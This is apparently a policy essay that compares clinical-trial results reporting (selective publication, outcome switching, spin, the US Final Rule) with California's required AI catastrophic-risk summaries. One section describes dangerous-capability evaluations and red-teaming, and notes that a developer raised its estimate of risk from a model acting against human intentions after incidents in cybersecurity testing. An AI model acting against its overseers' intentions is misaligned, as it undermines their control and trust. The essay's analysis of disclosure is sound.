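# Clinical trial results reporting mandates as a precedent for AI risk-assessment summaries

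## Background: trial registries and AI risk-assessment summaries

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests a medical treatment on people. Since 2007, United States law has required the company, university or hospital behind many such trials (the "sponsor") to post the results in a public registry, whether or not the treatment worked. The European Union imposes a similar duty under a regulation that has applied since 2022. Since January 2026, California has had a related rule for artificial intelligence, under which a large developer that releases one of the most powerful models must publish a summary of its own assessment of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

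### How a clinical trial works

Researchers start with a protocol, the written plan for the trial. *Step 3*, a guide for patients from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices), lists the decisions that go into a protocol: who may take part, how many people, for how long, at what dose, what the researchers will measure and when, and how they will analyse the data. A companion document, the statistical analysis plan, specifies the details of the analysis, such as how to count patients who drop out.

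In an imaginary trial of a drug for high blood pressure, researchers recruit 600 patients and split them at random into two groups, or "arms". One arm gets the drug and the other gets a placebo, a dummy pill. Randomisation is meant to make the arms alike in everything except the treatment, so that any later difference too large to be luck must come from the drug. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, a precaution known as masking.

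The protocol also names a primary outcome, the measure that matters most in judging whether the treatment works. *What definitions apply to this part?*, a section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the description of an outcome to include its name, the metric and the time point. If the description said only "blood pressure", researchers could look at the data and then choose between the upper and the lower reading, between week 4 and week 12, and between the average change and the share of patients who reached a healthy level. A sponsor could pick the best-looking of these eight possible results.

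Secondary outcomes, such as kidney function or quality of life in this example, matter less but are still part of the plan. A trial may have many, which is one reason to fix the primary outcome in advance. Statisticians conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false positive on any one test. If researchers run twenty independent tests on a drug that has no effect, the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

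An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence during a patient's time in the trial, whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused it. It counts as serious if it involves, for example, death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting incapacity. The definition is deliberately broad so that a sponsor cannot leave out a heart attack because its own doctors blame the patient's age. If the drug causes heart attacks, they should be more frequent in the arm that receives it than in the comparison arm.

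A new drug normally passes through several trials in sequence, and the FDA's guide gives typical figures for each phase.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and refine the design of phase 3 | About 33% |
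| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Test whether the drug benefits patients; detect rarer side effects | 25% to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | – | Monitor safety after approval | – |

Multiplying those percentages gives the overall success rate: only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 make it past phase 3. Because most drugs fail, the rules on publishing failed trials affect a large part of the evidence.

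### Why a failed trial may go unpublished

A company may keep a failed trial to itself because the news could hurt sales of a drug already on the market for another disease, alarm investors, or save a competitor the cost of the same mistake. Academic researchers have less money at stake, but they gain little from spending months writing up a treatment that did nothing, and journals have tended to prefer positive findings. The resulting skew in the published literature is called publication bias. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) presents the FDA's view that trials are less likely to be published if they miss their objectives, and that some studies never reach the public because the evidence conflicts with the investigators' financial interests or biases.

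Selective publication can mislead even when nobody falsifies anything. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one trial in forty of a worthless drug will seem to show a benefit by luck. If that trial is published and the other thirty-nine are not, a doctor who reads the literature will find one paper in favour of the drug and none against it. The regulator may know about the unpublished trials, since sponsors must send it their study reports. A public registry is meant for patients, doctors and other researchers, who do not see those reports.

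Concealment explains only part of the failure to report trial results. Califf and colleagues write that universities and other academic institutions lag behind industry in meeting the US reporting requirements. They also cite interviews in which trial staff named confusion about the rules and the submission process as a chief obstacle. A law designed for drug companies that hide results therefore also has to work for academic researchers who have trouble complying.

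### From voluntary registration to a legal duty

The official timeline in *History, Policies, and Laws* begins in 1997, when Congress ordered a public registry for trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000 and at first held mainly studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Registration remained voluntary for most other trials until 2005, when a group of leading medical journals made it a condition of publication. That same year, Maine passed a law requiring drug manufacturers to submit results as well. It repealed the law in 2011, after federal law had imposed many of the same requirements. The federal law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, required sponsors to register more types of trial and to submit summary results for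 some of them, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. The results database opened in September 2008, but the detailed regulation, NIH's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (known as the Final Rule), was not issued until September 2016 and took effect in January 2017. The European Union adopted its Clinical Trials Regulation in 2014 and began to apply it in January 2022, together with a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), and a requirement for a plain-language "lay summary" of each trial's results.

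US rules require a "responsible party", usually the sponsor, to register and report results only for an "applicable clinical trial". For drugs, that means a controlled trial of an FDA-regulated product after phase 1. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and results are normally due within 12 months of the final measurement for the primary outcome. The responsible party submits these as a results record, an entry made up of defined fields, or "data elements", such as the number of participants analysed in each arm.

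### Frontier models and dangerous-capability evaluations

AI risk-assessment summaries are much newer than trial registries, and their vocabulary is less settled. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system that takes large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models. California law instead defines the term by computing power, as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

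A model that can help a biologist design a vaccine might also help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks. In automated evaluations, the model works through scored problems, such as designing RNA sequences to a specification. In red-teaming, people, often specialists, probe the model and judge how much dangerous help they can get from it. Uplift studies are the closest to clinical trials because they compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Evaluators often test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, because they learn little about its capabilities when it refuses to answer.

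AI developers set capability thresholds in advance, and crossing one is supposed to trigger stronger protections. So a developer testing a model for weapons knowledge would rather find none, whereas a drug sponsor hopes to find an effect. For the developer, the equivalent of an embarrassing failed trial is a test on which the model did well.

The results usually appear in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which a developer publishes alongside a new model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre that reviews such documents for transparency and verifiability, describes them as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. Developers began publishing them voluntarily, which is another parallel with the early history of trial registration. In the opening findings of AGORA's *California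 SB 53* (2025), the state legislature noted that voluntary safety disclosure had become good practice in the industry but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators, no later than the day they release a new frontier model. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)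 compares with California's.

### What one summary says

The AI company Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) on 1 September 2026. The card describes a model that Anthropic offers in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. A newer version of the model, 5.2, followed in November. The card is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from coding benchmarks to the model's welfare. Its executive summary gives the catastrophic-risk findings in one paragraph.

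Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the model had reached the lower one, CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had not reached CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It released the public version with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and noted that findings from METR, an outside evaluation group, were consistent with this. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by the model acting against human intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity testing and referred readers to its longer *Risk Report* (2026) for the discussion.

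Much of this is judgement, and the paragraph reports no measured outcome of the kind found in a trial registry, such as "change in blood pressure at week 12, drug against placebo". According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, most of the CB-2 conclusion rests on human red-teaming, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. That may well be the best evidence available, but it is hard to put in a table and harder for an outsider to check, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

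The same executive summary includes a test of whether the model could run a political influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between high scores and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but under a trial protocol researchers would be expected to raise such objections before they saw the score, and Anthropic does not say in the summary when it settled on them. But Anthropic did disclose the score and its higher estimate of the risk from the model's own behaviour, which a company intent on hiding bad news would not have done.

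One system card cannot show how developers in general will behave, especially one from a company that published such documents before any law required them. Trial registries offer a much longer record of the same basic arrangement, in which the party with the most to lose from a bad result writes the public account of it. Researchers have had years to compare what sponsors planned with what they published, and to see what happened when the law specified the fields, when officials checked the entries, and when nobody collected fines. It is unclear whether that record predicts what AI developers will include in their summaries and what they will omit, because a trial sponsor reports one experiment against a written plan, while an AI developer reports an overall judgement drawn from dozens of tests.

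## Omitted outcomes and favourable framing in published trials

A journal article contains only what its authors chose to include, so finding a missing result requires a second record of the same trial, preferably one begun before the results are known. The FDA holds such records for new drugs. A company seeking approval must register its trials with the agency, submit protocols that fix the methods in advance, and report results by those methods. It also submits raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. The agency's reviews therefore cover trials that no journal published.

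### The antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews to check the published literature on twelve antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and, when they found none, wrote to the company to ask whether the results had been published.

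| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Most trials in the "questionable" row missed their primary outcome but had significant results on several secondary ones. A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), whereas the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%).

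The 11 disappointing trials that were published as positive are harder to guard against than the 22 that were not published. A careful reader may suspect that some trials are missing, but has little reason to doubt a published trial with a significant result. Each of the 11 articles highlighted a positive finding as if it were the main one. Nine omitted the planned primary result, and two gave it less prominence.

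Turner and colleagues also measured how much this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. They used an effect size called Hedges's g, the difference between the average scores in the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The overall effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's data for only the trials that reached a journal gave 0.37, so the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 gap, and the way authors wrote up the published trials accounts for the other 0.04.

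All twelve antidepressants still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled each drug's trials, including the unpublished ones. They could not establish whether companies had withheld manuscripts or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted a few trials as unpublished that had appeared in some form. The pattern extends beyond antidepressants. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* (2010) found examples of reporting bias in 40 medical conditions, involving around 50 treatments.

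In a follow-up under the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The later paper counts 4 of 37 older trials here, where the 2008 paper has 3 of 36.) Six others were never published. The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article, which pooled them, handled dropouts by a method other than the planned one, and reported a significant result in the abstract. The disappointing results of the separate trials began on the fifth page of the results section. Pooling alone would not have made the result significant, because the effect was not significant when Turner's team combined the two trials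 by the planned method.

Overall, the inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The team found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

It is unclear how much of the improvement in reporting is due to the 2007 law. Turner and colleagues think that policy changes played a major part, but they note that antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and a run of critical papers, so reporting might have improved anyway. Their list of trials offers some evidence that registration helped, since all 22 trials with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while none of the six unpublished trials has a number listed. But trials without a number may simply be older, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect that drug's history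 as much as registration.

### How outcome switching works

Switching outcomes within a trial is less obvious than hiding the whole trial, and authors can do it without reporting any false numbers. Suppose a company tests an ineffective pill for chronic back pain. The trial protocol names ten outcomes. The primary outcome is pain on a 100-point scale at week 12, and the other nine include walking distance, sleep quality, days off work and the use of other painkillers.

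1. The trial ends. Pain at week 12 differs by one point between the arms, with a p-value of 0.6. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the pill does nothing. A value below 0.05 meets the usual 5% standard.)
2. The company's analysts go through the other nine outcomes. Eight show nothing, but sleep quality favours the pill, with a p-value of 0.03.
3. The authors open the results section of their article with sleep quality and describe it as the main outcome.
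4. They move pain to a late table, or drop it along with several other outcomes "for reasons of space".
5. A doctor reads about a trial that set out to improve sleep in people with back pain, and did.

If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is significant by luck is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Half of such flukes would favour the placebo, which would not help the company. The chance of at least one fluke in the pill's favour is about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰), compared with 2.5% for the single outcome that the protocol named. Being free to choose the outcome afterwards therefore makes a false success about nine times as likely.

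In a real trial, outcomes tend to move together, since people in less pain sleep better, and that lowers the figure. Measuring each outcome at several time points raises it again. The harm comes from leaving out the nine results other than sleep. If the paper had listed all ten and marked the primary one, a reader could have discounted the sleep finding without any special training.

Selective outcome reporting is the general name for this practice of publishing some of the measured outcomes and omitting or swapping others, depending on the results. The hardest part to prove is that the results motivated the change, because an outsider with the protocol can see that an outcome changed, but seldom why. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as equipment failure or new research that discredits a measure halfway through the trial.

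### Protocols compared with articles

For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), the research ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg gave Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues rare access to their files on studies from 1994 and 1995. The researchers found protocols for 274 randomised trials, located journal articles for 102 of them, and compared the articles with the protocols. A typical trial had 27 outcomes, so its investigators had many to choose from when they published.

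Of the 82 trials with an identifiable primary outcome, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy, meaning that their published articles dropped a primary outcome, demoted it, promoted another in its place or introduced a new one. None of these articles mentioned the change.

It is much less clear whether trial investigators changed outcomes to get better results. The changes favoured significant results in 16 of the 51 trials and nonsignificant ones in 14, a nearly even split. They went both ways in 11, and Chan and colleagues could not tell the direction in the other 10. Chan and colleagues suggest that the count could understate the bias, because an author may, for example, drop a significant result that favours the comparison treatment. Still, the 62% measures unfaithful reporting, only some of which is demonstrably self-serving.

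The bias is clearer across outcomes in general. Chan's team called an outcome "fully reported" if the article gave enough data for other researchers to include it in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of several trials. In the median trial, half of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes did not meet this standard. Statistically significant outcomes had higher odds of full reporting than non-significant ones, by a factor of 2.4 for benefits and 4.7 for harms. An odds ratio of 2.4 would arise, for example, if trial authors fully reported 71% of their significant outcomes and 50% of the rest. The estimate for harms is imprecise because it comes from only 18 trials, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.

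Chan and colleagues also wrote to the trial investigators and asked whether they had left any outcomes out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said they had not, although their own protocols and articles showed that they had. Investigators who later gave reasons for omitting measures of benefit cited lack of statistical significance, lack of clinical importance and shortage of space equally often. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* (Chan and Altman, 2005) reports the same three reasons from investigators in a different set of trials. Some of these investigators probably thought they were tidying up a manuscript. That makes the problem harder to fix by appealing to honesty, because a researcher who considers a null result unimportant can omit it without feeling dishonest.

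### Asking journals for corrections

By 2015, the law required many trials to be registered, and leading journals had required registration for ten years. Anyone could now make some of the comparisons for which Chan's team had needed confidential files. A group at the University of Oxford decided to check trials as they were published and request corrections immediately. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) assessed all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with a protocol from before the trial or, if no such protocol was public, with the registry entry.

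The team assessed the trials against CONSORT, a guideline for trial reports that all five journals were publicly listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets authors change an outcome if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) did not meet the standard. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Authors also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

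The team sent a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
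| *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

*NEJM* had the best record on primary outcomes and printed none of the letters. *Annals* and the *BMJ* published all of theirs online immediately and had the worst records, though those records cover only eight trials in total. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, by which time most of an article's readers have probably already read it.

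*NEJM*'s editors replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that they lacked the space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol. That comparison had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The claim about space is also hard to reconcile with the five unplanned outcomes in the average article. *JAMA*'s editors thought the people who run the registries should deal with errors in registry entries. The editors of *Annals* published an unsigned critique in which they called pre-specification "not an altar at which to worship" and cautioned readers against relying on the project's assessments. They preferred protocols to registry entries, which they thought were often vague or out of date, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

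The editors had a point about judgement. Outcomes that seemed sensible at the start can turn out to be poor ones, and a count of discrepancies gives a forgotten secondary measure much the same weight as a swapped primary one. The Oxford team deliberately did not judge whether the changes flattered the treatment, so their 87% is a rate of undeclared departures from plan, not of bias. A 2015 systematic review they cite comes closer to measuring bias. It covered 27 earlier studies, eight of which had looked at the direction of the changes, and found that switching favoured significant results in about half the trials. Yet under CONSORT, authors need only disclose what they changed and why, which takes a sentence or two, and it is hard to see what medicine gains from leaving that out.

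Critics found few factual errors in the team's work. *NEJM* gave journalists a list of nine supposed errors in the team's assessments of two trials, but Goldacre and colleagues concluded that all nine objections were mistaken. In one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. Other readers found two genuine errors among 756 discrepancies. The 58 letters led to only one formal correction, which the *BMJ* issued on one trial's outcomes.

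Trialists were more willing to engage. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a second paper titled *COMPare*, analysed replies from 20 research teams and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. The analysts were judging replies to their own criticism, and some of the disputes are closer than they acknowledge. One team argued that it had settled its outcomes before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. This is a reasonable defence of the result, because a choice made blind cannot depend on which arm did better. It does not excuse failing to report the change in the article, because readers have no other way of learning when it took place.

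Another team objected that the project had counted each time point as a separate outcome, which produced 21 undeclared outcomes from two questionnaires on depression and anxiety. The trialists had not fixed any of those time points in advance, and the choice of week is among the easiest to make after seeing the data, so the count is reasonable even though it looks harsh. Some authors wrongly insisted that registries had no room for details of secondary outcomes. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, and a trialist with that many lists can match almost any article to one of them.

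### Heart trials before and after registration

If researchers were producing successes by choosing among outcomes, successes should become rarer once they have to name the outcome publicly. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a drop in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. The investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

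Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present any favourable outcome as the main result, the success rate after 2000 might have been similar to the rate before it.

Kaplan and Irvin state that their design cannot show cause, and medicine changed in other ways around 2000. Ordinary heart care kept improving, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparison treatments do not explain the change. Drug companies supported almost all the later trials, which ought to have made favourable results more likely.

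Another weakness is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before the article, a much looser requirement than registration before the first patient enrolled. Their tables show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened only in February of that year. Registering halfway through a trial can still stop authors from choosing the most favourable outcome after the analysis, but it is not equivalent to registering a plan at the start.

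The tables also show that the early and later trials tended to measure different outcomes, but this doesn't explain much of the drop in successes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of that kind. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes or other clinical events, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

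Very large trials tend to have disappointing results anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 of them, of which 33 (28%) showed a significant benefit from the treatment on the primary outcome. The rate was lower than this in the heart trials after 2000 and much higher in the earlier ones. Registration probably contributed to the change, but nobody can estimate how much from 55 trials with so many other factors involved.

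### Spin

A paper on the back-pain pill could report its outcomes scrupulously and still frame them favourably. It could report pain at week 12 first, label it as the primary outcome and give the p-value of 0.6, then conclude that the pill "was well tolerated and patients had a clinically meaningful reduction in pain over twelve weeks". That conclusion is true, but it omits that patients on placebo improved just as much.

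Researchers call the favourable framing of trial results spin. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results for primary outcomes* (Boutron et al., 2010) defines it as reporting that, whatever the motive, presents a treatment as beneficial although the primary outcome showed no significant difference, or that distracts readers from that result. Spin and selective outcome reporting often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a paper can report every outcome and still describe the results misleadingly.

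Favourable framing, or spin, is very common. *Level and prevalence of spin* found it in 57% of the abstracts and 67% of the main texts of 93 reports of heart trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant.

| Part of the article | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 11% |
| Results section of the abstract | 41% |
| Conclusions section of the abstract | 48% |
| Results section of the main text | 38% |
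| Conclusions section of the main text | 54% |

Deciding what counts as spin takes judgement, so another team might have found somewhat different percentages. But the ordering is what one would expect, because authors have more freedom in a conclusion than in a results section, where they have to report the numbers.

Frequent spin matters mainly if it misleads doctors, which Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested in a randomised experiment, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They collected abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome and had spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each one without it. Then they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten abstract. The clinicians had run trials, written trial reports or reviewed grant applications, and most worked in Europe or the United States, according to The ASCO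 Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

On a scale from 0 to 10, clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on average. The confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect may be very small. These clinicians were also more interested in reading the full article. They rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so they may have sensed a problem and still formed a better opinion of the drug. The two groups did not differ significantly on how important the study was or whether another trial should be run. The clinicians saw only an abstract, and some might have corrected their impression by reading further, but busy doctors often read only the abstract.

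Patients and caregivers seem to be more easily swayed than clinicians. In Boutron and colleagues' *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (2019), they read news stories about drug studies, with or without spin. For late-stage randomised trials, the average score for perceived benefit was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without, a gap of 2.3 points. The gaps were 1.7 points for laboratory studies and 1.8 for small early trials. All three gaps are more than double the effect on clinicians. The comparison with clinicians is rough because the texts and questions differed, but it fits the common-sense view that people with less training rely more on wording.

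Spin also appears in the press releases that journalists work from. In a sample of 70 press releases about randomised trials, 47% contained spin, as did the conclusions of 40% of the corresponding abstracts. The lay summaries that EU law requires have the same kind of reader as a news story, but they go from sponsor to patient without a reporter who might exaggerate the results or question them.

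### Fixed fields and free text

A results record with fixed fields would have made the misreporting in the first version of the back-pain trial much harder to hide. The company would have had to fill in a row for each planned outcome, with the number of patients and the average result in each arm. If it left out pain at week 12, anyone could see the blank, and a computer could flag it. If it presented sleep quality as the primary outcome instead, the registry entry's dated history would still list pain. The Oxford team's work shows that a record like this helps only if somebody compares the results with the plan, the plan is precise enough to compare with, and there is only one plan.

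Fixed fields can do very little about favourable framing when every field is filled in and every number is correct. The problem is then in a sentence about what the numbers mean, and checking for empty fields won't reveal it. Lawmakers could ban free text, but few patients could interpret the table that remained. They could also require the opening sentence to state the primary result, which would help a little, but the author would still decide how to write the rest.

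California's risk-assessment summaries are nearly all free text. No public registry lists the evaluations that a developer planned for a model, so an outsider cannot tell when one is missing. Since developers hope for low scores, a developer spinning a result would play it down, for instance by arguing that the test was too easy or the conditions unrealistic. Such arguments may well be right. A form with one line per planned evaluation would at least ensure that the score appeared alongside the argument.

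## The 2016 Final Rule: what a US results record must contain

When Congress ordered sponsors to post trial results in 2007, there was no public database of tabulated results to copy. Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2016), in *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov*, describe the law's list of required results information as a "minimum reporting data set", the basic information a reader needs to understand a trial. All four worked at NIH, which runs the registry and issued the Final Rule, so they explain the choices behind it as insiders.

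The rule governs how researchers report the data they have collected, not how they run a trial or what they measure. Sponsors may post more than the rule requires.

### A results record, table by table

Suppose the imaginary trial of a blood-pressure drug has ended, with 300 patients in each arm. With invented numbers, the core of its results record might look like this. (Systolic pressure is the upper reading, in millimetres of mercury, or mmHg.)

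| Part of the record | Entry | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | Started | 300 | 300 |
| | Completed | 270 | 282 |
| Baseline characteristics | Mean age in years (standard deviation) | 58 (10) | 58 (10) |
| | Women | 141 | 147 |
| | Mean systolic pressure, mmHg (standard deviation) | 152 (12) | 152 (12) |
| Primary outcome: change in systolic pressure from baseline to week 12 | Patients analysed | 270 | 282 |
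| | Mean change, mmHg (standard deviation) | −9 (14) | −5 (14) |
| Serious adverse events | Patients with at least one | 12 of 300 | 6 of 300 |
| | Heart attack | 4 | 1 |
| Other adverse events above 5% | Dizziness | 27 (9%) | 12 (4%) |
| Deaths from any cause | Patients who died | 2 of 300 | 1 of 300 |

The participant-flow table counts everyone assigned to an arm as having started, even if they never took a pill. Here 30 people left the drug arm early and 18 left the placebo arm, which might mean that the drug is hard to tolerate. NIH does not require the sponsor to list the reasons, but the sponsor must describe any significant events between enrolment and assignment. In some trials, for example, everyone takes the drug for a few weeks before assignment, and those who do badly on it leave before the count begins.

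The baseline table describes the patients in each arm and in the trial as a whole. It must give age, sex or gender, and race and ethnicity, or a statement that the researchers did not collect them. It must also include any starting measurement that the researchers used to analyse the primary outcome, which in this trial is blood pressure. If the drug arm had started at 160 and the placebo arm at 150, a reader would judge the later changes differently.

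Each primary and secondary outcome gets its own table. The sponsor names the measure, metric and time point when it registers the trial. Zarin and colleagues explain that when results are due, the sponsor must also specify how it combined the patients' data, such as by averaging the changes or by counting the patients whose pressure changed by more than 5 mmHg. NIH also requires the unit of measurement, a measure of spread or precision, and a label identifying the outcome as primary, secondary, "other pre-specified" or post hoc (chosen afterwards).

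A company does not have to say at registration how it will combine the data. It could register "change in systolic pressure at week 12" and then choose between reporting the average change and the number of participants whose pressure changed by a given amount, after seeing both. A reader would have to check the statistical analysis plan to find out which one the researchers had intended.

If the number of patients analysed differs from the number assigned, the sponsor must explain why. In the invented record, the explanation would be that 48 people had no reading at week 12. A sceptical reader can then test how much the missing readings matter. If none of the 48 had improved, the average fall would be 8.1 mmHg on the drug (270 × 9 ÷ 300) and 4.7 on placebo (282 × 5 ÷ 300). The drug's advantage would shrink only from 4 mmHg to 3.4.

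The outcome table also includes the statistical tests. For each one, the sponsor identifies the arms compared and the type of test, and gives either a p-value with the method used or an estimate of the effect, with a confidence interval if the researchers calculated one. In this record, the estimate would be a difference of −4 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.3 to −1.7. The sponsor must report the analyses that researchers planned and carried out. It must also report any analysis of a primary outcome, even if it was unplanned, that the sponsor publicised, for example in a press release, or that the FDA requested, before the results for that outcome went to the registry.

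Sponsors do not have to report outcomes that the protocol labels as exploratory. A sponsor could in principle use that label for everything except the primary outcome and post a very short record, but it would have to apply the label in the protocol, before it knew which outcomes looked good.

Sponsors enter much of this information through menus and number fields. They choose the type of figure in an outcome table from a short list that includes the mean, the median and a count of participants. NIH removed an option called "log mean" from the list because only three of more than 22,000 records with results had used it for a baseline measure, all of them wrongly.

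### Three tables of harms

The sponsor must list every type of serious adverse event in one table, with the number of people affected and the number at risk in each arm. A second table covers other adverse events that affected more than 5% of patients in any arm, and a third counts deaths from any cause. Zarin and colleagues explain that readers often could not tell from earlier records how many people had died during a trial.

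The 5% threshold keeps the list of minor complaints manageable, but it can exclude a real side effect. In an arm of 300 patients, the sponsor has to report an event only if it affects at least 16 of them. If 15 people on the drug had nosebleeds and nobody on placebo did, the sponsor could omit nosebleeds from the record, even though such a split would occur by chance less than 1 time in 30,000.

Sponsors must also state the period over which they collected adverse events and whether they did so systematically, for example with a standard questionnaire for every patient, or only recorded what patients happened to mention. These fields matter because a drug will seem safer if nobody asks about side effects. Both were optional before the Final Rule.

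If the lead investigator is not an employee of the sponsor, the record's administrative fields must show whether any agreement restricts that person from discussing or publishing the results after the trial.

### The protocol and the analysis plan

Along with the tables, the sponsor must upload the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan, including all amendments approved by an ethics board. NIH's 2014 draft of the rule relied on the data elements alone, but commenters persuaded the agency to require these documents too. One argued that journal editors were receiving manuscripts whose outcomes did not match the registry, and that a public protocol would help editors tell which outcomes researchers had planned.

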